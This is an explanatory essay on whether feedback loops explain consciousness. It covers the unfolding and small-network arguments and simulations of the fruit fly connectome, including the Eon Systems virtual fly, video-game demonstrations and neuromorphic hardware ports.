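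A functionalist can accept that software loops count and still doubt that the language model's loop is enough for consciousness. In Lamme's theory, the visual areas exchange signals while they are all still processing the same picture, whereas the model's early stages have finished with one token before they receive the next. A supporter could answer that the model builds up a line of thought over many tokens, but this is more like a person rereading their notes than two visual areas exchanging signals.

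On the physical reading, the returning token is a number in memory, like the one in cell 100, which the hardware fetches when an instruction requires it. Somebody could even write each token on paper and type it back in without changing the algorithm. Under IIT, whether the computer is conscious would still depend on the chips, and the answer would be the same if they were calculating the weather.

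Chandaria and colleagues combine different theories and readings of the evidence into a single probability that current language models can be conscious. The result ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on their assumptions. They warn that the range reflects this dependence and isn't an empirical estimate. Much of the variation comes from how much weight they give each level of description, including the computation and the physical causes beneath it.

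## The loop-free copy and the ten-neuron loop

Two thought experiments challenge the idea that feedback explains consciousness. In one, a network without loops does everything that a looping network does, so loops seem unnecessary for consciousness. In the other, a loop of a few neurons meets a theory's requirements for consciousness but seems too simple to be conscious, which suggests that having a loop isn't enough.

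### Unrolling a loop

You can remove the loop between neurons A and B, without changing their activity, by building a new pair of units for every moment. A₀ and B₀ represent the neurons at the start, A₁ and B₁ represent them one moment later, and so on. In the original, each neuron determines what the other does next, so in the copy A₀ sends a signal to B₁ and B₀ sends one to A₁. Each later pair connects to the next in the same way.

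| Moment | A's unit | B's unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A₀ = 1 | B₀ = 0 |
| 1 | A₁ = 0 | B₁ = 1 |
| 2 | A₂ = 1 | B₂ = 0 |
| 3 | A₃ = 0 | B₃ = 1 |

The copy needs eight units to cover three steps. Its activity alternates just as the neurons' does, but each unit acts only once and no signal returns to an earlier unit. If the neurons also receive signals from outside, each moment's signal goes to the pair of units for that moment.

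The same method works for any network that updates in steps. Copying a network of *N* neurons over *T* steps takes *N* × *T* units, plus *N* more for the starting state. You have to choose a finite period before you build the copy. Real neurons change continuously, so the steps must be short, and whatever a neuron retains, such as its voltage, has to pass to the unit that represents the same neuron at the next step.

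A fruit fly's brain has about 139,000 neurons. A loop-free copy that runs for one second in one-millisecond steps needs about 139 million units and 2.7 billion connections. A copy with as many units as a human brain has neurons would run for about ten minutes.

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, rely on a more general mathematical proof that recurrent and feedforward networks can both approximate any input-output function as accurately as you like, given enough neurons. Such a copy only has to match the original's outputs, and its intermediate steps may be completely different. Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) don't dispute that such copies are possible. Albantakis and Tononi cite a 1965 computer science theorem to the same effect, though they add that a feedback-free version may not always be practical.

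Brains may have loops because loops save space and energy. Doerig and colleagues think brains are recurrent because they have to fit inside a skull, and Barron, Halina and Klein similarly suggest that recurrence first spread because it saved energy. If so, feedback could be a good sign of consciousness in humans even if consciousness doesn't consist of feedback.

### Four premises and a dilemma

The unfolding argument has four premises.

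1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in the study of consciousness means measurements based on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent system, there are feedforward systems with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. If two systems have the same input-output function, no experiment can tell them apart without measuring their internal workings.
4. Scientists can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the brain basis of consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

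Some theories, such as Lamme's and IIT, hold that consciousness requires loops. Supporters of such a theory could accept that the loop-free copy is conscious, in which case the theory is false. Or they could insist that the copy isn't conscious, although it gives the same answers in every experiment. Doerig and colleagues say that the second option puts the theory outside science, since the only reason to believe the copy isn't conscious is that you already believe the theory.

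They illustrate the dilemma with an imaginary implant. A surgeon replaces the parts of someone's brain that process sound with a loop-free device, which turns the same incoming impulses into the same outgoing ones. The rest of the brain can't detect the change, and the patient still talks about enjoying the sound of rain. If the patient still experiences sound, that experience doesn't need loops in the sound-processing areas. If the experience has gone, nothing the patient says or does will reveal the loss.

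The argument also works in reverse. You can insert a recurrent device with a very high Φ, IIT's measure of integration, into a feedforward network, then add a stage that cancels the device's effect on the output. The network behaves as before, but according to IIT it is now highly conscious. With the right device, the network could report seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it experiences the smell of ham.

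Doerig and colleagues go too far when they conclude that Lamme's figure-ground experiments can't support his theory because a feedforward system could produce the same reports. The monkeys' brains had return signals, and the experiments are evidence about how those brains work. Similarly, an electric car shows that cars can run without petrol, but it doesn't cast doubt on the evidence that a particular car burns petrol. The unfolding argument is a stronger objection to the claim that recurrence is the same thing as consciousness in any system, which is the claim you would need in order to apply Lamme's results to a fly or a computer.

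Theories that define consciousness by what a system does are supposed to escape the unfolding argument. Doerig and colleagues sketch a feedforward version of the global workspace, the system that broadcasts information across the brain in Dehaene's theory. Each layer preserves the information by copying it to the next, and other networks can read it from any layer. This version still broadcasts, so it meets the theory's requirement if broadcasting is what matters. But if a supporter says the workspace must be recurrent, the unfolding argument applies to that theory as well.

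### Looking inside the system

The most direct reply denies premise 4. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog post about a published defence of IIT, says the defenders are willing to use what is known about a human's internal structure when comparing a human with a black box. If they are right to do so, the human and the copy are not empirically identical, because a scan would show loops only in the human.

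Scans would distinguish the two, but it's harder to say what the difference would mean. Human brains have both loops and the functions that loops make possible, so we would expect a scan to track consciousness reliably in people whether the loops themselves matter or only the functions do. Separating these possibilities would require someone who had only the loops or only the functions, like the patient with the implant, and the two sides would disagree about whether to believe that patient.

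Still, IIT seems testable. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, points out that the theory makes predictions about healthy adults, including that neurons can contribute to an experience while they are silent, as long as their connections work. Researchers are testing this prediction, and a clear failure would count against IIT regardless of what a loop-free copy might do. A success would be less decisive, because it would support the theory's account of human brains without showing that it holds for every physical system.

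### Knowing your own experience

Albantakis also objects that the unfolding argument leaves out first-person experience, and this objection amounts to denying premise 1. You know without any measurement that you are conscious, so you can check that your own reports are backed by experience. You also have good reason to trust other people's reports, because they are built like you. Nobody can do this check on the copy, so its report that it is conscious doesn't refute a theory that implies it isn't.

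The original team defended their argument in Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. They reply that science can't use pure first-person experience as data, because experience can be measured only through reports, brain activity and the relation between them. They add that IIT undermines itself. If the same reports can accompany any experience or none, then experience has no influence on reports, and we can't trust what people say about their experiences. But IIT starts from such statements, including that experiences are unified.

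Albantakis is right that the copy's reports deserve less trust than a person's. But other people's similarity to you is a poor argument for loops in particular, because they also have a cortex, cells and an evolutionary history like yours, any of which might make their reports trustworthy. The same reasoning gives little support to the claim that insects are conscious, since they differ from us in most of these ways and can't report anything in words.

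The second objection is more serious for IIT than for Lamme, whose theory came from experiments rather than axioms about experience. IIT's supporters could reply, as they would about Shanahan's simulated Tononi, that experience causes a conscious person's reports but not the copy's, though this would only persuade someone who already accepts IIT.

### Damage, growth and learning

You can also question premise 2 by asking how much of the original loop the copy reproduces. Suppose you cut the connection from B to A in the original when A is firing and B is silent. A still makes B fire at the next step, but B's signal can't reach A, so both neurons are silent from the second step onwards. If you cut the matching connection in the copy, from B₀ to A₁, the copy keeps alternating because B₀ was silent anyway. To imitate the damage, you would have to cut the connections from B₀ to A₁, from B₁ to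 A₂ and from B₂ to A₃.

Learning causes a similar mismatch. When a synapse in a fly's brain gets stronger, the change affects every later signal through it. The copy has a separate connection for each millisecond, and strengthening one doesn't strengthen the next. Growth is a problem too, because a neuron that the fly won't develop until next week has to be in the copy's later layers from the beginning.

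A better copy can handle learning and growth. Its designer can treat the strength of each synapse as another value to calculate and pass forward, which for a fly's brain would add about 2.7 billion values for every second. Given a finite lifetime and enough units, this copy can learn whatever the fly learns. The reply therefore works against a simple unrolled network with fixed connections, but not against every copy.

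Damage is harder to deal with. Doerig and colleagues count electrodes and magnetic pulses as inputs, so a copy of a person would have to respond correctly to a pulse over V5, one of the areas whose feedback researchers have tried to interrupt. But the copy has a new version of V5 for every millisecond, and somebody has to decide which of them a given pulse affects. The copy will pass if its designer builds in a translation from each possible intervention to its proper effect, but it will fail if the experimenter can do the same physical thing to both systems. Premise 2 holds for stimuli and behaviour, but whether it holds for surgery depends on what counts as the same input.

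*When philosophical nuance matters* argues more generally that some of the unfolding argument's assumptions are unwarranted, and that consciousness research should therefore reject the method the argument prescribes.

### A problem for almost every theory

Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel think the unfolding argument blames the wrong culprit. In *Falsification and consciousness*, they describe how scientists test any theory of consciousness. From a participant's report, the experimenter infers an experience. From the participant's brain activity, the theory predicts one. If *o* stands for all the data from a trial, the theory fails when

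inf(*o*) ∉ pred(*o*),

which means that the inferred experience isn't among those the theory predicts.

Suppose a woman reports seeing a cat, and the theory also predicts from a scan of her brain that she sees one. If she is replaced by a system that gives the same report but has internal workings from which the theory predicts no experience, the experimenter will still infer that the system sees a cat. Either the theory or the inference must then be wrong. The loop-free copy is one such system, but a suitably programmed computer would work equally well.

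Kleiner and Hoel prove that if internal workings can always vary in this way while the reports stay the same, then either the theory is already false or every inference from a report is mistaken. This holds for any theory that makes at least two incompatible predictions. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes a similar difficulty for IIT, since the process that supposedly produces consciousness need not accompany any particular behaviour.

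You might avoid a conflict between a theory's prediction and a system's report by defining consciousness as whatever the system can report. The prediction then depends entirely on the report. But Kleiner and Hoel prove that such a theory is either already false or impossible to falsify. They think this arguably applies to some versions of global workspace theory, which Doerig and colleagues had considered safe.

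Other sciences avoid the problem because they can measure both sides of a relationship independently. A physicist testing a theory of temperature can measure the motion of molecules and also use a thermometer. In consciousness research, the scan and the report come from the same physical system, and no instrument detects the experience itself.

Restricting the tests to humans to avoid this problem would exclude a machine's reports, but Kleiner and Hoel object that it would also exclude the behaviour of other animals as evidence about consciousness. Someone who dismisses the copy on these grounds would also have to dismiss the honeybee's success at learning across a gap as evidence. Kleiner and Hoel also suspect that the problem would return even in humans, because magnetic stimulation could change the relevant activity in a person's brain without changing the person's report.

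Their two theorems cover the extreme cases, in which internal workings and reports are either completely independent or completely tied together, but there are cases in between. Most people would trust a report less if they learned it came from a recording, so they already let a system's insides affect how they interpret its behaviour. A theorist could discount the loop-free copy's reports on similar grounds, but those grounds would have to be independent of the theory under test. A recording is easy to dismiss because it would say the same thing whatever you asked it, whereas the loop-free copy would answer your questions.

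### Consciousness in fewer than ten neurons

In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) ask how small a system can be and still meet the requirements of a theory of consciousness. The table gives their examples and one for global workspace theory from *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020).

| Proposed basis of consciousness | A small system that has it |
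|---|---|
| Recurrence | Two neurons connected to each other |
| Synchronised firing | Three interconnected neurons |
| Competition that settles into a stable state | Seven neurons |
| Complex connectivity | Nine neurons in three weakly linked groups |
| A loop of perception and action | A thermostat, modelled as two neurons |
| Global broadcasting | Two outer neurons and a small recurrent workspace |

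Few people believe that any of these systems is conscious. If none of them is, the property on the left isn't enough for consciousness, and the theory needs a further condition.

Unlike the other examples, the thermostat has no internal feedback. One neuron senses the temperature and signals another, which switches the heater. If the thermostat is set to 20 °C and the room is at 18 °C, the heater comes on and warms the room until the sensor's new reading turns the heater off. The loop runs through the air in the room, like the loop through a laptop's fan. Lamme's theory therefore excludes the thermostat, although it might include the two neurons. The thermostat is a problem for theories that base consciousness on the sensorimotor loop.

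The nine-neuron system is less convincing. Herzog and colleagues designed it to score highly on an early measure of complexity by Tononi and Gerald Edelman. The three neurons in each group agree on one binary digit after another by majority vote. The first vote takes 100 milliseconds, and each later vote takes half as long as the one before, so they can agree on any number of digits within 200 milliseconds. But the eighth vote would take less than a millisecond, about the length of a single nerve impulse. The example shows that a system can score highly on the measure with few units, but it doesn't show that nine real neurons could work this way.

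### Accepting a spark of experience

You could accept that the two neurons are conscious in some minimal way. Tononi does, and Herzog and colleagues report that Lamme has taken a similar view. Albantakis argues that any complete theory will have an implication like this. If a theory states what is sufficient for consciousness, some simplest system will qualify, and the strangeness of that result doesn't show that the theory is wrong.

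There is no way to check whether a system of two neurons is conscious. With people, experimenters can compare a picture that someone sees with the same picture when a mask hides it. They can't make such a comparison with two neurons, so Doerig and colleagues consider any line between conscious and unconscious small systems arbitrary unless the theory has an independent argument for it.

If a few neurons can be conscious, large brains pose a problem too. A human brain might contain billions of conscious subsystems, and the theory has to explain why you seem to have only one experience at a time. Herzog and colleagues imagine two separate three-neuron networks, each conscious, and ask whether connecting them would produce one mind, two or several. A theory based on recurrence alone has no answer, but IIT does, because it counts only the overlapping system with the highest Φ as conscious.

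### Asking for a bigger network

Having only two neurons may not be a good reason to rule out consciousness. Herzog and colleagues see no reason to think that a chain of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its immediate neighbours, is more capable of consciousness than a chain of three. Albantakis calls it unscientific to add a minimum size merely to avoid an unwelcome result.

A size requirement can be reasonable without an exact threshold if we understand why size matters. We know three cars can't make a traffic jam, even if we don't know how many can, because we understand how crowding slows traffic. Nobody has a comparable explanation of how experience appears as the number of loops grows. Lamme's requirement that recurrence extend over enough space and time also lacks such an explanation.

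A minimum size wouldn't favour insects over computers. A laptop has far more transistors than a honeybee has neurons, and many of them form tiny feedback loops. A threshold that includes the bee and excludes the laptop would have to be based on something other than the number of parts or loops.

### Asking for the right organisation

The more promising answer is that a conscious system has to do something specific with its loops. Lamme requires the loops to organise a percept, and Klein and Barron require them to maintain a model of a moving animal with needs and a past. Neither the two neurons nor the thermostat does anything like that.

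Precise requirements can usually be met by small systems. Herzog and colleagues note that a model of attention may need only one extra input from a second group of neurons, and that a pocket calculator beats most people at finding the square root of 2. Doerig and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off. If a theory defines its key process precisely, some tiny network can usually carry it out. A vague definition, such as one that appeals to "thought" in the everyday sense, excludes tiny networks, but then nobody can tell which animals or machines qualify.

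Doerig and colleagues also criticise Klein and Barron for not comparing conscious and unconscious cases when they identify consciousness with a process. This criticism is partly unfair, because Klein and Barron do rely on such comparisons when they discuss coma and anaesthesia. It applies better to their claim about the contents of the model, since those comparisons don't separate the model from everything else that stops working in an unconscious person.

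If the two-neuron loop is excluded because of its organisation, then organisation provides most of the explanation. In 2007, Herzog and colleagues still regarded recurrence as necessary, because individual neurons respond too briefly to keep a stimulus active for the few hundred milliseconds that conscious perception seems to take. According to the later unfolding argument, which Herzog helped to develop, recurrence is in principle unnecessary even for this, since a long enough series of layers can keep the information active instead.

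### The insect and the computer without their loops

These arguments rule out the simple inference that an insect is closer to consciousness than a computer because its brain is full of feedback. A loop-free system could, in principle, behave exactly as the insect does. And if two neurons aren't conscious, pointing to many more loops isn't enough without an account of what they do. Neither argument shows that insects lack experience or that computers have it.

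The arguments apply differently to loops in software. Programmers' tools often remove loops from a program to make it run faster, by writing out the repeated instructions in full. The seven-instruction program for A and B ends with a jump back to the start. To run it for three steps without a loop, you could delete the jump and write the other six instructions three times, for a total of 18. It's hard to believe that experience could depend on that change. A functionalist would do better to look at how the program's states affect one another, which is the same in both versions.

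A laptop running the unrolled program still has loops in its hardware, so it isn't a feedforward system. A physically loop-free copy needs separate hardware for every moment, like the eight units above. According to IIT, the 18 instructions therefore make no difference to whether the laptop is conscious. But under the same theory, replacing a fly's brain with 139 million one-way units for each second of activity would remove the fly's consciousness, if it had any.

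Chandaria and colleagues apply the same distinction to Lamme's theory. They say a deep feedforward network that mimics a recurrent one is algorithmically equivalent to it, so if the theory is about computation, the copy could be conscious too. If the theory is about physical causes, the copy doesn't qualify, because influence runs only one way and its parts don't constrain each other. Their claim of equivalence is more convincing for an unrolled network, which goes through the same states as the original, than for a copy that only matches its outputs. Albantakis gives the extreme case of a giant table that lists the right output for every input, and asks what behaviour could show that such a table contains a global workspace. Functionalists may have to look inside a system too, even if they aren't looking for physical loops.

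Someone who still wants to rank the insect above the computer can require physical recurrence, as IIT does, and accept that very small loops may be conscious. Or they can base the ranking on what the insect does with its loops, but then a computer that did the same job in the same way would rank just as high.

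## The simulated fruit fly

Researchers can now roughly simulate an insect's brain on an ordinary computer. They take the wiring diagram of a real fruit fly's brain and program every neuron in it to follow the same simple rule. The program contains the fly's feedback loops, but the computer running it has no matching physical loops.

### Two numbers per neuron

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons from an early version of the female map. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up incoming signals, gradually loses them, and fires if the total reaches a threshold.

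Two numbers describe the neuron's state. One is its voltage, *v*, and the other is its incoming signal, *g*, also in millivolts (mV). They change according to

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* + 52)) / 20 and d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / 5,

with time in milliseconds. Without input, the voltage drifts back to its resting value of −52 mV. When another neuron fires, its signal arrives 1.8 milliseconds later and changes *g* by 0.275 mV for every synapse between the two, upwards if the sender is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. If *v* rises above −45 mV, the neuron fires, and its voltage goes back to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

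Suppose neuron A has 100 excitatory synapses onto neuron B, which is at rest. When A's signal arrives, B's *g* jumps to 100 × 0.275 = 27.5 mV. The computer then works in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. In the first step,

*v* rises by 0.1 × 27.5 / 20 ≈ 0.14 mV, to −51.86 mV, and

*g* falls by 0.1 × 27.5 / 5 = 0.55 mV, to 26.95 mV.

The next step starts from these new values. B's voltage peaks at about −47.7 mV after 9 milliseconds, which is too low for B to fire. But if another neuron with 100 synapses onto B fires at the same time as A, the two signals together push B over the threshold. If B also has synapses onto A, B's signal completes the loop by reaching A 1.8 milliseconds after B fires.

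Shiu and colleagues used the chemical each neuron probably releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. They treated the about 55% of neurons that release acetylcholine as excitatory and the 38% that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory. They also treated the remaining 7%, which release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, as excitatory, although their real effects are more complicated.

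Glutamate can excite or inhibit in flies, and researchers can't yet tell which it does at each connection. When the team made it excitatory throughout the model, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, so some of the model's successes depend on the assumption that glutamate inhibits.

The researchers adjusted only one value to fit the fly's behaviour, the 0.275 mV per synapse. They chose it so that a sugar signal of 100 impulses a second drove a feeding neuron at about 80% of its maximum rate. When they raised or lowered it by 30% and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, at least 90% of the model's predictions stayed the same.

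### What the 95% measures

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, a folding mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. The result therefore depends on the fly's particular wiring, not just on the network's size.

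Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. The model unexpectedly predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding on weak sugar but couldn't fully suppress it on strong sugar, whereas bitter-sensing neurons could. The team confirmed both predictions by using light to activate the neurons in living flies.

In their largest test, the researchers activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, in the model and in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make MN9 fire, and activating 10 of those made the flies lift the proboscis. It predicted that the other 95 would not make MN9 fire, but 4 of those also made the flies lift the proboscis. The model's predictions were therefore correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%.

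This is probably the source of a 95% figure that later spread widely. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reposts an announcement by Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, in which he says the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". El Español's *Científicos de EEUU logran 'subir' el cerebro de una mosca* (2026) turned this into a claim that the digital fly behaves like a real one 95% of the time.

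The test covered a single movement, with a yes-or-no answer for each type of neuron. Most types did not move the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106, or 87%. The model's main achievement was finding 10 of the 14 types that did lift it. Shiu and colleagues found that 91% of all 164 predictions they tested were correct, or 84% when this screen is excluded.

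These experiments mostly followed signals from the senses to a motor neuron or a command neuron. They give little information about whether the simulated fly's return connections, such as those into its optic lobes, work as they do in a living fly.

### Giving the model a body

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes Wissner-Gross, who called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors".

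Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The company combined the model by Shiu, who now works there, with a published model of the fly's motion vision and a simulated body with 87 joints. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds of simulated time.

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Food under a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
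2. The brain model calculates its response.
3. The software reads a few of the brain's output neurons and converts their activity into simple commands. Two types of neuron control steering and another controls forward speed. Others start grooming, and MN9 starts feeding.
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what it senses next.

Eon calls this a complete sensorimotor loop, but its engineers had to supply much of it themselves. For example, the wiring diagram doesn't specify how sharply the fly should turn when a steering neuron fires 40 times a second. The engineers chose such values by hand, and Eon describes the choices as somewhat arbitrary.

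The brain model moves the legs only indirectly, through separate controllers trained to imitate walking flies. Eon compares its approach to predicting a car's movements from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The virtual fly uses only a few of the neurons that run from a real fly's brain to its nerve cord. Visual signals enter the brain model but have little effect on what the fly does, so Eon calls them "decorative". The company also warns that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

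Outsiders couldn't check how well the parts worked together. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model was already public, but Eon had not released the new part that connected it to the body.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks later, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team showed that a realistic walk can be misleading. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how they connected a simulation of the nervous system of a nematode, a worm without legs, to a virtual fly body. They then trained an artificial neural network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the virtual body walked like a fly.

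Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, suspects that a random network could also make Eon's virtual body walk. He says it's unclear, without more details from the company, whether Eon's model is any more accurate than a random network. Shiu accepts that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

The criticism applies most clearly to walking, which the trained controllers produce. The brain model has more influence over when the fly stops to groom or eat, and the shuffling experiment suggests that the real wiring matters at least for feeding. Eon could repeat that experiment with the body attached. If a fly with shuffled connections still found its food, cleaned itself and ate, the connectome would contribute very little.

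### Flies that play Doom

Because the male connectome includes the nerve cord, a simulation based on it can trace a command to the neurons that drive the legs and wings. Within days of the connectome's publication in September 2026, programmers had connected it to video games.

The software engineer Alex Wormuth used the simulated fly to play the shooting game Doom. Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) explains that his program converts the brightness of each frame into signals for 3,335 visual neurons, and its colours into signals for another 811. It then converts the network's activity into turns, steps and shots. When the character gets hurt, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, which imitates the teaching signals in a fly's brain. After thousands of rounds, the character still couldn't survive.

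*Creierul unei musculițe a fost cartografiat* (Moise, 2026) adds that connections in this model can change with experience, but the project's documentation doesn't claim that the model has learnt anything. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* describes Jessica Paquette's version of Super Mario 64, in which Mario keeps jumping into a wall.

Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, is more generous and sees the games as evidence that a mapped brain can turn arbitrary sensory data into useful decisions. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, disagrees. He looked for the code behind the demonstrations, and most of those he found don't show a full loop from sensation to action. In Beat Saber, players slash at blocks in time to music. The creator of the fly version acknowledged that it had trained too heavily on one song, couldn't play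 others, and made little use of what it saw.

Other projects add a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, or adjust the connectome's connections until the output is right. Mineault thinks this makes the connectome irrelevant, because the training could produce the behaviour by itself, as it did in Brunton's worm-fly.

The Doom fly forms a loop in a weak sense, because its commands change the next frame. A thermostat forms a loop in the same sense. Mineault sets a higher standard, under which the fly's own wiring has to turn what the fly senses into what it does. One could check this by replacing the picture with random noise. If the fly still played just as well, that would show the picture wasn't guiding its actions.

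Mineault also states that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. His criticism of the demonstrations supports the first claim better than the second. People have experiences in dreams, when their brains are largely cut off from the outside world, so an incomplete sensorimotor loop doesn't rule out consciousness. Even if someone completed the loop, we still wouldn't know whether a program can be conscious.

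By late September there were hundreds of these demonstrations. Webb (2026) agrees in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* that the simulated fly is unlikely to feel anything, but still finds the games troubling and isn't sure why.

### What the equations leave out

Shiu and colleagues list many of their model's omissions. Others are clear from the equations, which include only a voltage and an incoming signal for each neuron.

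| Feature | In a living fly | In the 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| Neuromodulators | Dopamine, small proteins and other chemicals change how neurons respond, for example when the fly is hungry | Dopamine is an ordinary excitatory signal, and the small proteins are missing |
| Gap junctions | Current passes directly between neurons, often in both directions | Missing, because the brain images don't show them |
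| Graded signals | Some neurons vary their output smoothly without firing | Every neuron either fires or is silent |
| Plasticity | Experience strengthens or weakens synapses | Every connection keeps its strength |
| Metabolism | Neurons use energy to maintain their voltage and repair themselves | The resting voltage is a fixed number |
| Electric fields | Activity in one neuron can slightly alter the voltage of its neighbours without a synapse | Neurons affect one another only through synapses |

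Some of these omissions cause errors. A type of neuron called Usnea helps to start feeding, but the model failed to predict this. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene in Usnea that neurons need to make signalling proteins, flies behaved much as they did when these neurons were silenced altogether. Usnea therefore seems to rely on signals that the model doesn't include.

The model's neurons also don't fire until someone stimulates the model. This matters because much of a brain's inhibition acts on neurons that are already active. For example, activating the neuron Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom does this by silencing Scapula, a neuron that normally inhibits the feeding circuit. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so activating Phantom has no effect.

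Many of the fly's feedback loops may adjust ongoing activity, but the model has no baseline activity for them to adjust. Even a strong sugar signal activates only 455 of the 127,400 simulated neurons, less than 0.4%. In the anaesthesia experiments, awake flies showed feedback from the central brain to the optic lobes even without any particular stimulus, whereas the simulated brain under the same conditions would be less active than the brain of a fly under isoflurane.

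Adding the missing features would make the model more accurate. Whether it would also bring the model closer to consciousness depends on what consciousness requires.

### Would any theory call it conscious?

Chandaria and colleagues sort theories of consciousness by the level at which a system has to resemble a conscious one: behaviour, computation, internal causes, the organisation of a living organism, or the organism's relationship with its environment. Some theories also restrict what the system can be made of. The simulated fly resembles a real one more at some of these levels than at others. Suppose that living flies are conscious.

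Computational functionalists would call the simulation conscious if it performed the right computation. They can reasonably say that the present models don't, since these models have no changing needs or background activity and most can't learn. But programmers could fix these inaccuracies by adding equations. If a much better model reproduced everything that matters about the fly's computation, these functionalists would have to accept that it was conscious on any laptop that could run it.

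Klein and Barron hold that consciousness requires an integrated model of a moving animal with needs and a past, so they would probably reach a similar conclusion. Eon's fly has a body to move, but it has no memory and largely lacks internal states such as hunger and satiety. A version that grew hungry, remembered where it had eaten and weighed food against danger would be a much stronger candidate for consciousness.

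Integrated information theory (IIT) also implies that the simulated fly isn't conscious, but better equations wouldn't change that conclusion. Adding dopamine or gap junctions to the program would change the numbers in memory, but not the computer's circuits, which IIT analyses.

Anil Seth takes seriously the possibility that only living things can be conscious. In his account, a brain constantly predicts and regulates the state of its body to keep the animal alive, and feelings such as hunger are part of how it does this. Neurons are themselves living cells that have to keep themselves alive. He therefore doubts that anyone can separate a brain's computation from the living material that carries it out, the way they can separate a program from a laptop.

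A real neuron uses energy to pump charged particles across its membrane and keep its resting voltage near −52 mV, and it dies if it can't get that energy. In the model, that voltage is just a number in an equation. A programmer could add a fuel supply that runs down, but the laptop would keep working normally if a simulated neuron ran out.

A functionalist can reply that metabolism matters only because it gives the brain something to regulate. If so, a simulated body with simulated needs might do just as well. Seth's view identifies what the simulation lacks, but he still has to explain why experience depends on a real risk of death when the same control system could respond to a simulated one.

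The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith also thinks life is important, but he puts more weight on the physical activity of nervous systems. Brains send signals from cell to cell, and they also produce rhythms and electric fields that extend across many cells. A conventional computer can calculate these patterns, but its own electrical activity doesn't take the same form. He would therefore deny that a simulated fly on a laptop is conscious, even if it behaved exactly like a real one.

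Flies do have such activity, and isoflurane changed it in the anaesthesia experiments. But a rhythm that disappears when a fly becomes unresponsive may be only a by-product of the signals between its neurons, much as an engine's hum stops when the engine does. To support the view that the fields contribute to experience, researchers would need to show that the fields themselves affect what the brain does, and even that wouldn't be enough to establish it.

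### The same wiring on other chips

The fly's wiring can be kept the same while the hardware is changed, for example by using neuromorphic chips. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) transferred the 2024 model to 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. Together, the chips contain 1,440 small processing cores, each with its own memory instead of the shared memory a laptop uses.

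Suppose neurons A and B are on different cores. When A fires, its core sends a message to B's core, which adds the signal to B's input. When B fires, its core sends a message back in the same way. No central processor has to read one neuron's state and update the other's, so the feedback loop is more physical than the one between the laptop's memory cells.

Two cores that exchange messages are still not much like two neurons with synapses between them. All the cores send their messages over a shared network, and an address stored in memory determines where each message goes. Each core also simulates almost 100 neurons on average, and these neurons share its circuits. Two neurons on the same core may therefore be related much like two numbers in a laptop's memory.

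The chip also merges connections that are separate in the fly. One neuron in the model receives signals from 10,356 others, which is too many for a core's memory. Wang and colleagues solved this by letting inputs of the same strength share a single entry. After they also rounded off the most extreme strengths, no neuron needed more than 165 entries. These changes hardly matter to a functionalist, because the neuron still receives nearly the same total signal, but they matter more under a theory that requires the hardware's causal structure to match the brain's.

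Specialised hardware doesn't always make the loops more physical. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) put the whole male connectome on a single reconfigurable chip, which runs slightly faster than real time with typical input. Each of its 42 processing lanes updates about 4,000 of the 166,700 neurons, one after another, and a separate memory holds the connections. This arrangement is more like a laptop's than Loihi 2's.

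To fit all the neurons onto the chip, Ye stored each one's state in 24 bits instead of 41. When he compared the two formats, only 42% of the impulses matched exactly, but the overall activity was almost identical, with correlations above 0.99. A trained program that used the network's activity to recognise handwritten digits gave the same answer in both formats for all 10,000 test images.

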